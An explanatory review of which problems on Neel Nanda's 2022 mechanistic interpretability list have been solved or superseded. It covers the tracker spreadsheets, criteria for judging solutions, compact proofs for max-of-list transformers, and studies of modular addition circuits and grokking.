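# Which of the 2022 concrete mechanistic interpretability problems were solved or superseded

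## The two 2022 lists and the ideas needed to read them

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study a trained neural network's weights (the numbers set by training) and activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input) to work out what algorithm it runs. Nobody writes that algorithm down in advance. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs well, and researchers have to reconstruct the algorithm afterwards, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. In 2022 the field was small and young, and two publications from that year contain many of the questions its researchers wanted answered.

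The earlier list is the set of open questions for other researchers at the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, a paper that Elhage, Hume and colleagues at Harvard University and the AI company Anthropic published on 14 September 2022. They trained very small networks on artificial data to study how a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

Neel Nanda began the much longer list three months later, in December. He had worked at Anthropic with Chris Olah on the inner workings of transformers and was by then an independent researcher. He was about to join DeepMind's language model interpretability team when the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him. *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* consists of an introduction followed by nine posts, one for each category of problem. He wrote mainly for newcomers who wanted to know where to start,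 so each post covers why the area matters, then practical advice and reading, then the problems.

The two lists overlap. The first eleven items in Nanda's superposition category are experiments with the models from the Anthropic paper, and the category's last item, 4.45, is to pick one of that paper's open problems.

### Nine categories and 339 items

The item numbers come from Jay Bailey, who put the problems into a public Google Sheet while reading the sequence. *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability* explains that Bailey wanted to help people scan the problems quickly and avoid duplicating one another's work. The sheet, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, has one column for finished work and another for work in progress. A contributor named Kunvar later made a copy with filters on the document platform Coda, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.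 The Coda copy also has a card view, *Card View for COP*, with a count of the items in each category. Either version serves as the tracker for the list.

| Category | Items | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Toy language models | 23 | 1.1: How completely can one explain a single neuron in a one-layer model? |
| 2. Circuits in real models | 38 | 2.4: How does a model form a three-letter acronym? |
| 3. Algorithmic problems | 33 | 3.8: How does a small model add or subtract five-digit numbers? |
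| 4. Superposition | 45 | 4.24: Does information about word position get dimensions of its own? |
| 5. Training dynamics | 38 | 5.1: Why does a model learn five-digit addition in a separate jump for each digit? |
| 6. Techniques, tooling and automation | 59 | 6.20: Can a program find induction heads automatically? |
| 7. Image models | 18 | 7.14: Do curve detectors appear suddenly during training? |
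| 8. Reinforcement learning | 22 | 8.16: Can one interpret a small agent trained on a grid world? |
| 9. Learned features | 63 | 9.18: Does a model keep track of how deeply brackets nest in code? |

Nanda's reasons for including problems varied by category. He liked toy language models, which have one to four layers, because mechanisms found there might recur in large models, as one already had. Algorithmic problems have a known right answer, which makes an explanation easier to check, though he was generally less excited about them than about some other categories. He included learned features because researchers barely understood the parts of a transformer that contain a large share of its parameters. He included techniques, as *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation* explains, because a network has an extremely large number of possible circuits, a researcher who finds one must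 still verify it, and the field lacked an established toolkit.

The counts add up to 339, well above the 200 in the title. Many of the 339 are sub-questions. Item 6.49, for instance, is to build a program that compares the outputs of two models, and items 6.50 to 6.53 are four things to do with it. Items 1.19 to 1.21 are one question, whether a three-layer model corrects a two-layer model's mistakes, split by type of mistake. Other items have no answer to find. Six are invitations to "choose your own adventure", and item 9.62 is a request to add something to Neuroscope, Nanda's website showing which texts most activate each neuron. So a claim that researchers have solved some percentage of the list means little unless the reader knows which items were counted.

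The tracker's wording is also often shorter than Nanda's and occasionally different. Item 3.4 in his post concerns a one-layer transformer trained to do modular subtraction, but the Coda copy replaces the transformer with a "1L MLP", a simpler kind of network. Both versions of the tracker include a request to check the original post before starting on a problem. The Coda copy also drops final zeros, so item 1.10 appears there as a second item 1.1.

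### Difficulty, stars and how Nanda chose

Nanda rated every problem by difficulty, with the beginner in mind. The counts below are of the single letters in the Coda copy.

| Rating | What Nanda meant by it | Items |
|---|---|---|
| A | A good beginner problem: a few days to two weeks, after some preparation | 64 |
| B | Approachable for beginners, but a substantial project of at least several weeks | 169 |
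| C | Harder or fuzzier, perhaps a two- to three-month intern project | 91 |
| D | Ambitious, and only a rough idea that needs a good deal of planning first | 15 |

He called these very rough guesses, especially the time estimates. He gave a range, such as B–C, when a problem had an easy version and a hard version. The Google Sheet keeps the ranges, but the Coda copy gives each item one letter, usually the easier one, so the counts make the list look a little easier than Nanda judged it to be. Of the 64 beginner (A) problems, 25 are in the learned features category, and most of those 25 are searches for neurons of a particular kind. The categories on image models and reinforcement learning have no A problems.

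In the original posts, Nanda starred the problems he found exciting and said the choice was entirely a matter of his own taste. The tracker omits the stars.

Nanda was writing for people entering the field, so he focused on concrete problems where he thought it would be easiest to make progress and left out many directions he considered potentially impactful but less concrete. Quick progress on the list is therefore partly a result of how he selected the problems, and it is weak evidence about the questions he left out. By July 2024, he no longer recommended the list as a reliable source of problems to work on.

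### Inside a transformer

Most of the items concern transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-Based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is a technical introduction, but a few ideas are enough to follow the list.

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A **transformer layer** normally consists of attention, which moves information between positions in the text, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", for example, attention can carry information about the tower to the final "of", where the model has to predict "Paris", and the MLP can then transform that information. After the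 last layer, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token. GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model that comes up often in the list, has twelve layers. The tracker's "2L" is short for two layers, and an "attention-only" model is one without MLPs.

The vector at each position, as it travels up through the layers, is the **residual stream**. A layer adds its output to this vector and leaves the earlier contents in the sum. If r₀ is the vector at the start, and aₗ and mₗ are the outputs of attention and the MLP in layer l, then after L layers the stream holds

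r_L = r₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_L + m_L).

This makes a transformer easier to analyze. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the logit for "Paris" is also a sum, with one term for each component. A researcher can calculate, for example, that one component adds 2 to it and another subtracts 0.5. The list's name for this calculation is direct logit attribution.

Each attention layer contains several **attention heads** that run in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the residual stream at the current one. The head's QK circuit determines where the information comes from, and its OV circuit, which has separate parameters, determines what is copied. Item 2.26 concerns a simple case, head L4H11 in GPT-2 Small (layer 4, head 11, counting from zero), which attends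 very sharply to the previous token.

MLPs are made of **neurons**. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, passes it through a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. The most basic of these functions is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The list also often mentions two alternatives, GELU and SoLU. A typical problem, item 1.3, is to find a neuron that responds to "ice cream" and raises the score of "sundae". Nanda recommended one-layer models for this work because no later layer processes a neuron's output before it reaches the logits. He wrote that nobody had yet published an example of a fully understood transformer neuron.

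### Features and superposition

A **feature** is a property of the input that a network represents, such as a left-facing curve in an image or the fact that a passage is Python code. This definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues found a satisfactory one hard to write, considered three working versions, and warned against settling on one too early. They were more definite about the form features take, which they supposed to be directions in the space of activations. For example, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". On this view, if two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, the network's activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

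Some features have a neuron to themselves, particularly in the early layers of image models. But many neurons are **polysemantic**, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that fire on both poetry and dice. Polysemanticity makes research much harder, because someone who had seen such a neuron fire only on poetry would be confident in a wrong description of it.

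One explanation is **superposition**, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions and the features interfere with one another as a result. In their opening example, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored more than two, along directions that were no longer at right angles.

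A network can store two features in a single number, h = x₁ − x₂, and reconstruct the first as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0, then h is 0.8 and the network correctly reconstructs 0.8 and 0. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is 0.5, then h is 0.3 and the network reconstructs 0.3 and 0, so both values are wrong. This error is rare if the features rarely occur together, and the network uses one dimension instead of two. The model in the paper is the general case, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x is the list of features, the columns of W are their directions, and b is an adjustable offset that helps filter out small amounts of interference.

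Polysemanticity and superposition are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, whose directions run diagonally between the neurons' axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many dimensions as features. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

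### Circuits and how to test them

A **circuit** is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. In one image classifier, researchers found a neuron that detects cars by combining the outputs of earlier neurons that detect car parts. Its weights favour windows at the top and wheels at the bottom.

The most important language-model circuit for understanding the list contains the **induction head**, an attention head that finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, a text might contain "Katy Johnson" and, some lines later, "Katy" again, with each name a single token. In an early layer, a previous-token head adds information to the residual stream at "Johnson" that the preceding token was "Katy". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Katy" uses this information to attend to "Johnson" and copy it into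 the prediction. The induction head depends on the previous-token head's output, so the circuit needs at least two layers. Researchers at Anthropic, including Nanda, first found the circuit in two-layer attention-only models, and by the time of the list he had seen induction heads in every model he and his colleagues had examined. This precedent was behind his interest in toy language models.

Attention patterns alone can mislead, so researchers also intervene in the network as it runs. **Ablation** means removing or overwriting a component's output to see what depends on it. The replacement may be zero, the component's average output, or its output on some random input, and the choice can change the conclusion. In GPT-2 Small, ablating the first MLP layer ruins the model's performance. This shows that the rest of the model relies on the layer, but not what the layer does. Explaining the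 damage is Nanda's item 2.30. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. GPT-2 Small completes "John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task known as indirect object identification (IOI). If a researcher deletes an important head in the circuit for this task, other heads later in the model partly take over its work.

**Activation patching** is a more selective experiment. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. For example, the inputs might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the measure might be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". If this difference is 4 on the first sentence and −4 on the second, and copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises it to 2, that head alone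 has restored 6 of the 8 points between the runs. Comparing two cities also largely cancels out irrelevant effects, such as that of a component that favours European capitals in general and so raises both logits. The method is less reliable when an answer depends on several components jointly, because replacing one of them may change very little. Nanda listed the search for such cases as item 6.5.

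## How to judge whether a listed problem is solved

Many items in the tracker are topics more than questions. Item 3.5, for example, reads "Taking the minimum or maximum of two ints". Training a small model to pick the larger of two integers is easy, but explaining how the model does it is harder, and researchers can disagree about when an explanation is good enough. A fixed procedure for judging whether an item is solved at least shows where they disagree.

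1. Restate the item as a claim that could fail. For item 3.5, the claim might be that a small transformer attends mostly to the larger number and copies it to the output. An experiment could refute this, for example by showing that the attention always goes to the last number. Some items don't survive this step. No result could refute "Explore Deep Double Descent" (item 3.29), so it doesn't belong in a count of solved problems, and neither do the invitations to choose your own adventure.
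2. Search for work on the item. The tracker is a reasonable place to start, but volunteers fill it in, and a researcher who answers a question may never have heard of the list. It helps to search for the task by name and to follow citations forward from the first relevant paper.
3. Check that the work answers this item. The model, the task and the question all have to match. Item 2.37 asks how addition works and is one of the problems about larger language models. The Google Sheet lists an explanation of addition in a small transformer trained for that purpose, and two posts about a toy transformer that subtracts. Those are relevant to item 3.8, on arithmetic in small models. A language model that learned to add from ordinary text may do it quite differently.
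4. Grade the evidence. The grades run from an explanation that merely fits the behaviour up to a mathematical proof.
5. Assign one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Solved | The item's question has an answer in its own terms, and the answer has passed a stated test |
| Partly solved | Researchers have answered a narrower version, or their answer leaves a known part of the behaviour unexplained |
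| Superseded | Later work changed the method or the unit of study, and researchers stopped asking the question without answering it |
| Unanswered | A search finds no work that answers the item, and nothing has made the question pointless |

"Superseded" is the easiest verdict to misuse, because a question can go out of fashion and still be a good one. When the list was about a year and a half old, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published its own project ideas, explaining that many of Nanda's no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. That alone does not make those problems superseded, because the verdict requires a specific replacement, such as studying directions that a second network learns to pick out of the activations instead of studying single neurons. A verdict of "unanswered" depends on how well someone searched, and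 one overlooked paper can overturn it.

### Three grades of evidence

The weakest evidence is that an explanation fits the behaviour. A researcher looks at attention patterns, weights or example texts and finds what the explanation predicts. Most projects start with this kind of evidence, and it rules out many bad ideas, but several explanations can fit the same observations.

Ablation and activation patching provide stronger evidence. If an explanation implies that a component is irrelevant, deleting it should not hurt performance. If it implies that one head carries the answer, overwriting that head's output should change the answer. These predictions are more likely to fail if the explanation is wrong, because nobody used the altered model's behavior to come up with it. The results still cover only the inputs and interventions that someone tried.

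The strongest evidence is a proof, based on the explanation, that the model's accuracy over all the inputs in question is at least some number. The proof must use the explanation because anyone can prove the accuracy of a small enough model by running it on every possible input, without explaining how it works.

The evidence needed to count an item as solved depends on the question. Item 4.10 is about what happens to the toy models of superposition if GELUs replace the ReLUs, so a careful run of the experiment is enough. Most items are about how a model does something. An answer to one of these should survive ablation or patching before the item counts as solved, and an explanation that only fits the behaviour makes it partly solved at best. Requiring a proof would be too strict, because the best-known attempt to turn explanations into proofs used models with one layer, one attention head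 and no MLP, on a task very close to item 3.5.

### Finding the largest number in a list

The Google Sheet's entry for item 3.5 links to a notebook and has a note, dated 10 July 2023, about work on the maximum of a list and "some work towards formalising in Coq", a program that checks mathematical proofs. The Coq files belong to Jason Gross. About a year later he published the results of the larger project that grew out of this work, but the entry doesn't link to the paper.

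In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers differ only in their random seed, and each has a 32-dimensional residual stream and makes its prediction at the last position in the list. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible lists.

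The explanation is that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. The model's weights fit this well. Raising a number by 1 raises its attention score by 1.236 on average. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the score, so each increase of 1 multiplies a number's attention by about 3.4. For the list 50, 52, 51, 20, these averages imply that 52 gets 73% of the attention, 51 gets 21%, 50 gets 6% and 20 gets almost none.

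Gross and colleagues also split the matrix of attention scores into its independent components. The largest was around 620 times the size of the next, and it depended on the number being attended to but hardly at all on the number in the last position. When the head copies a number, it reliably gives that number the biggest boost unless the number is below about 7. Only around 0.01% of lists consist entirely of such small numbers.

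All of this is evidence that the explanation fits, but the model might still have used the order of the numbers, which the explanation treats as irrelevant. To test this, the researchers set the position-dependent part of the attention scores to zero. Average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%, whereas it would have fallen if the model had needed the order.

#### From an explanation to a proof

The proofs have the form

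accuracy(M) ≥ C(M),

where M is a model and C is a program that takes the model's weights and computes a number. Gross and colleagues prove once, for every model of this architecture, that the output of C never exceeds the true accuracy. Running C on a particular model then completes the proof for that model. Almost all of the proof's length is in this last step, so they measure length by the number of arithmetic operations C needs.

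A program that always outputs zero is correct but uninteresting. So is brute force, which runs the model on every list and outputs its exact accuracy, but takes about 2⁴⁷ operations. An explanation is useful for finding a program that outputs more than zero and takes fewer operations than brute force.

The first reduction in computation comes from how attention works. A head takes a weighted average of the numbers it reads, so, roughly speaking, a mixture of wrong numbers can do no more harm than the worst of them alone. To verify the list 5, 9, 30, 12, C can check simpler lists that keep 30 as the largest number and 12 in last place, and contain either 5 or 9 but not both. If the model gets all of these right, it gets the original right too. The same simpler lists cover a great many originals. C also assumes the worst possible order, so it doesn't have to try each order separately. The amount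 of computation now grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, so the researchers call this the cubic proof.

Shorter proofs need the rest of the explanation. A number ten below the largest gets less than 1/200,000 as much attention as the largest, so C can group sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case. It can also replace the matrix of attention scores with its one large component and bound the error.

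These shortcuts have to be chosen carefully. Suppose C must find the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but can vary only two of the three variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately and adding the results can give too low an answer, because each minimum may use a different value of y. For example, if f is 0 when y = 0 and 10 when y = 1, while g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, the sum is always 10 but the separate minimums add up to 0. A better method is to average g over z, then add that average to f and subtract it from g before minimising the two terms separately. This gives the correct answer of 10 here, and it works well whenever g depends mainly on y. The researchers knew from their interpretation which parts of the model behave this way.

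| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Proved accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | No explanation | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The separation of attention, copying and the direct path around the head | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | The full explanation, used less carefully | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points. The models are equally accurate in every row, so these drops come from the looser bounds of the shorter proofs.

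The concessions are large because a proof has to allow for the worst case. An ordinary ablation tests one replacement for an unexplained part of the model, but in a proof the researcher has to assume that part takes whatever values would do the most damage. So the 70.2% is compatible with an explanation that is almost entirely right. It means that a proof based on this explanation can't rule out failure on the other 29.8% of lists.

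Gross and colleagues found that these worst-case errors build up quickly. Replacing the matrix of attention scores with its largest component introduces only a small error. But when they separately simplified each of the matrices whose product forms it, and assumed that the errors combined as badly as possible, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice. If they are right, this will be a serious obstacle to proofs about larger models, however good the explanations of those models are.

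The method scales much better than brute force as the list gets longer. For twenty numbers, brute force would take around 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average and runs in under two minutes.

A proof can also be used to score an explanation. Among proofs that used only the largest component of the attention scores, the bound tended to be tighter for models in which that component was more dominant, even at the same proof length. More accurate explanations therefore tended to give better guarantees. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents this as the main advantage of compact proofs, because they can be used to grade the accuracy and simplicity of a mechanistic explanation from any source, while clustering and circuit analysis come with their own tests. Gross and colleagues, however, could only slightly shorten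 the part of the proof that deals with copying, and the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the models.

Researchers have kept working on formal guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) is about finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) combines experiments on publicly available models with proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language.

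Item 3.5 itself counts as solved, with a small mismatch. The item is about two integers, and the published results are for lists of four, five, ten and twenty. Agrawal worked on a preliminary experiment with two, which should be the easier case, though a model trained only on pairs could in principle learn another method. Anyone can check this directly, because the same 64 numbers form only 4,096 pairs. The item says "minimum or maximum", so a solution for either is enough.

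### What the trackers can and cannot tell

Counting the tracker's filled cells would be much quicker, and at least one person has done it. In July 2023, a user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, opened the market *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* Twelve problems had existing work at the time. At one point before the market closed, traders predicted a final figure of 23%.

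The market resolved at 14%. Its creator found 29 problems with existing work, divided by 200 and rounded down. Dividing by all 339 numbered items would have given 8.6%. Despite the market's title, neither percentage is the share of problems solved, because the rules counted any problem with existing work in the tracker. The tracker defines existing work as "completed posts, papers, or other documents", so a hackathon write-up counts as much as a proof.

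The entries are also very uneven across categories. These are the filled cells for the first three in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*:

| Category | Items | With existing work | Which ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Toy language models | 23 | 0 | – |
| 2. Circuits in real models | 38 | 6 | 2.2, 2.7, 2.12, 2.18, 2.19, 2.37 |
| 3. Algorithmic problems | 33 | 10 | 3.1, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 3.8–3.12, 3.31 |

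Including item 3.3 brings the count for category 3 to 11. That problem is to interpret an MLP trained on modular addition, but someone has replaced its text with two links about the maximum of a list. Those links belong at item 3.5.

No toy language model problems were counted as solved, but traders in a companion Manifold market on which categories the solved problems would come from expected 14% to come from that category. They expected 17% to come from algorithmic problems and 27% from circuits in real models.

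Contributors were unsure about some of the cells they filled in. The contributor for 3.4 believed the linked student project was a partial solution. The note at 3.11 is that a paper "may tackle" the problem, and the one at 3.31 links a conceptual post. Other cells have no comment, so the reader has to compare the paper with the problem. Item 3.10 is to interpret a model trained on graph problems, so a theorem about which graph problems transformers can solve would not be enough. Item 3.12 is to train models on automata (simple machines that move between a fixed set of states), interpret the models, and compare the result with existing theory. An analysis of a model trained on some other task would not solve it.

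The two versions of the tracker don't agree either. The Google Sheet lists work for problems 2.37 and 3.8, but the Coda copy, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doesn't. The Coda card view for category 2, *Circuits in the wild*, marks existing work for 2.7 and 2.18 but not for 2.19, for which the Google Sheet also lists work. The creator of the Manifold market found work for 6.2 only in the Coda copy.

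Empty cells are also unreliable. Item 3.20 is to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT, a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Several groups have studied this model in detail, but the cell is blank in both versions. Some filled cells contain work that doesn't answer the item, and some answered items have no entry, so the number of filled cells is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the number of problems solved.

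## Modular addition and how circuits form during training

Modular addition is not on Nanda's list, because he and his colleagues had already explained how a small transformer does it. He used that work as his example of a good analysis of an algorithmic problem, and in several items he asked for the same analysis of a similar problem. Other researchers have since re-examined the explanation many times.

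Adding modulo P means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by P. Clocks work modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The input is "a b =", and the network predicts the answer at the equals sign. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

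### Adding numbers by rotating them

The network treats each number as an angle and each addition as a rotation.

1. The initial token vectors, known together as the embedding, place the numbers on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. The vector for a therefore contains cos(wa) and sin(wa).
2. The attention and MLP layers add the two angles by means of the identities

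   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

Each cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise. The logit for c is a weighted sum of these cosines over all the frequencies in use.

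Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. At frequency 1, each step around the circle is 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, so 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, while 6 has cosine 0.623 and sine −0.782. The first identity gives (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. Those are the cosine and sine of 102.9 degrees, which is where 2 sits on the circle. Step 3 then produces these scores:

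| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer (2) leads its neighbours (1 and 3) by only 0.38. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the use of several circles to this imprecision. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are far apart on another, so the circles' contributions to wrong answers cancel and the lead grows to 3.5.

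### The evidence for the rotation algorithm

Of the 56 distinct frequencies for P = 113, the network used five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix that converts neuron activations into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of these frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues projected the neuron activations onto those directions, the sines and cosines of w(a + b) that step 2 should produce explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

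This evidence shows that the explanation fits, but the ablations were a harder test. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss (the error in the predicted probabilities) considerably, while deleting everything except those frequencies lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the neuron activations raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

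### What happens before a network groks

The same networks show **grokking**. They soon get every training pair right but do badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). Then, after around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%.

Nanda and colleagues used the algorithm to look for hidden progress during the plateau. They measured *restricted loss*, the loss when only the five key frequencies are kept in the logits, which falls as the general solution improves. They also measured *excluded loss*, the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to rely on the general solution, even for pairs it had memorised.

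| Phase | Epochs | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss and excluded loss fall together, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly and the weights shrink sharply |

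So the sudden improvement comes after the circuit has formed, when the network loses what it had memorised. The likely cause is weight decay, a training rule that pulls all weights towards zero. The rotation circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does. The networks did not grok at all without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, and with enough training data they generalised without a delay.

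He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, on addition modulo 23. It also memorised first, then generalised in two stages. But the waves were already growing during memorisation, at many frequencies within each neuron, and weight decay later pruned all but the strongest. Memorisation in this network was a messy version of the final solution, whereas the restricted and excluded losses in the transformer suggest a separate mechanism. The architectures differ, so both descriptions may be right.

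### A second algorithm: the clock and the pizza

Within months, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed that similar networks could reach the same answers in another way. They named the rotation algorithm the Clock. The Clock has to multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b, which attention can do because a head multiplies the vectors it reads by its attention weights. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 with its attention fixed at a constant value, and it still learned to add without this source of multiplication.

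Their explanation, the Pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. Viewed from the centre, the midpoint lies at half the total angle, w(a + b)/2, or exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints along one line through the centre, and the network needs to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. ReLU neurons can do this by doubling the angle. Two of them make an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score for c is approximately

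|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first factor weakens the signal when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the first factor is only 0.22 at frequency 1, but it is 0.90 at frequency 2 and 0.62 at frequency 3, so the other circles can make up for the weak signal at frequency 1.

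Because of the extra factor, the logit for the correct answer should depend on a − b under the Pizza algorithm but not under the Clock. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a score they called distance irrelevance, which is 0 if the correct logit depends only on a − b. The score was 0.17 for the network with constant attention and 0.85 for the ordinary transformer. When they reduced the constant-attention network's embedding to a single circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

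Next they varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Networks with weak attention became Pizzas and those with strong attention became Clocks, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to become Clocks. Some networks seemed to contain both, and many fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly had embeddings that passed the researchers' strict test for circles.

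These findings showed that networks trained on the same sums do not always use the same method. They did not refute the analysis of the original network.

### The dispute over permutations

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda proposed a generalisation of the rotation algorithm, arguing that networks learn many group operations by representing each element as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. A group is a set with a way of combining its elements that satisfies certain rules. Numbers under modular addition form a group, as do the 120 ways of reordering five objects, which are combined by applying one after another.

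Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same set-up for reorderings of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons sort the inputs into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group. In the simplest example, the two blocks are the reorderings that take an even number of swaps and those that take an odd number. Combining an even reordering with an odd one gives an odd one. A neuron can receive +1 for an even left input and −1 for an odd one, with the signs reversed for the right input. It then fires only when the left input is even and the right is odd, so the result is odd whenever it fires.

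Most neurons use smaller blocks, such as all reorderings that put object 1 in fifth place. The left and right contributions to such a neuron cancel exactly when the result belongs to its block, so if the neuron fires, the result is outside the block. With five objects and five places, there are 25 such blocks, and knowing which ones contain the result identifies it. Stander and colleagues examined what almost every neuron computes and tested the proposed circuit with causal experiments. They had to put extensive effort into working out why their interpretation differed from the earlier one, even though the task was very simple and well understood.

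### One description for all the variants

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one procedure. It compares this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one recover a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 5 that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2 and remainder 2 when divided by 3 is 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, here {1, 3, 5} and {2, 5}, and only 5 is in both.

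A prime such as 7 has no smaller factors to give those remainders, but frequencies can narrow the answer similarly. In the table for 3 + 6, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 1, 2 and 3, frequency 2 to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues call such sets approximate cosets, because their members are close together on the circle for that frequency but not strictly equivalent.

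They also calculated how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random and adds their cosines with equal weight, then with probability at least one half the right answer leads every wrong one by more than δm, provided that

m > 2 ln n / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For n = 113 and δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, and the number that trained networks used followed the same curve.

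The experiments covered networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and with prime and composite moduli. The input to nearly every first-layer neuron was close to a wave in a plus a wave in b. When the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100% over a large range of training settings. In deeper transformers, the later layers also needed waves in a + b. With the composite modulus 66, the networks favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

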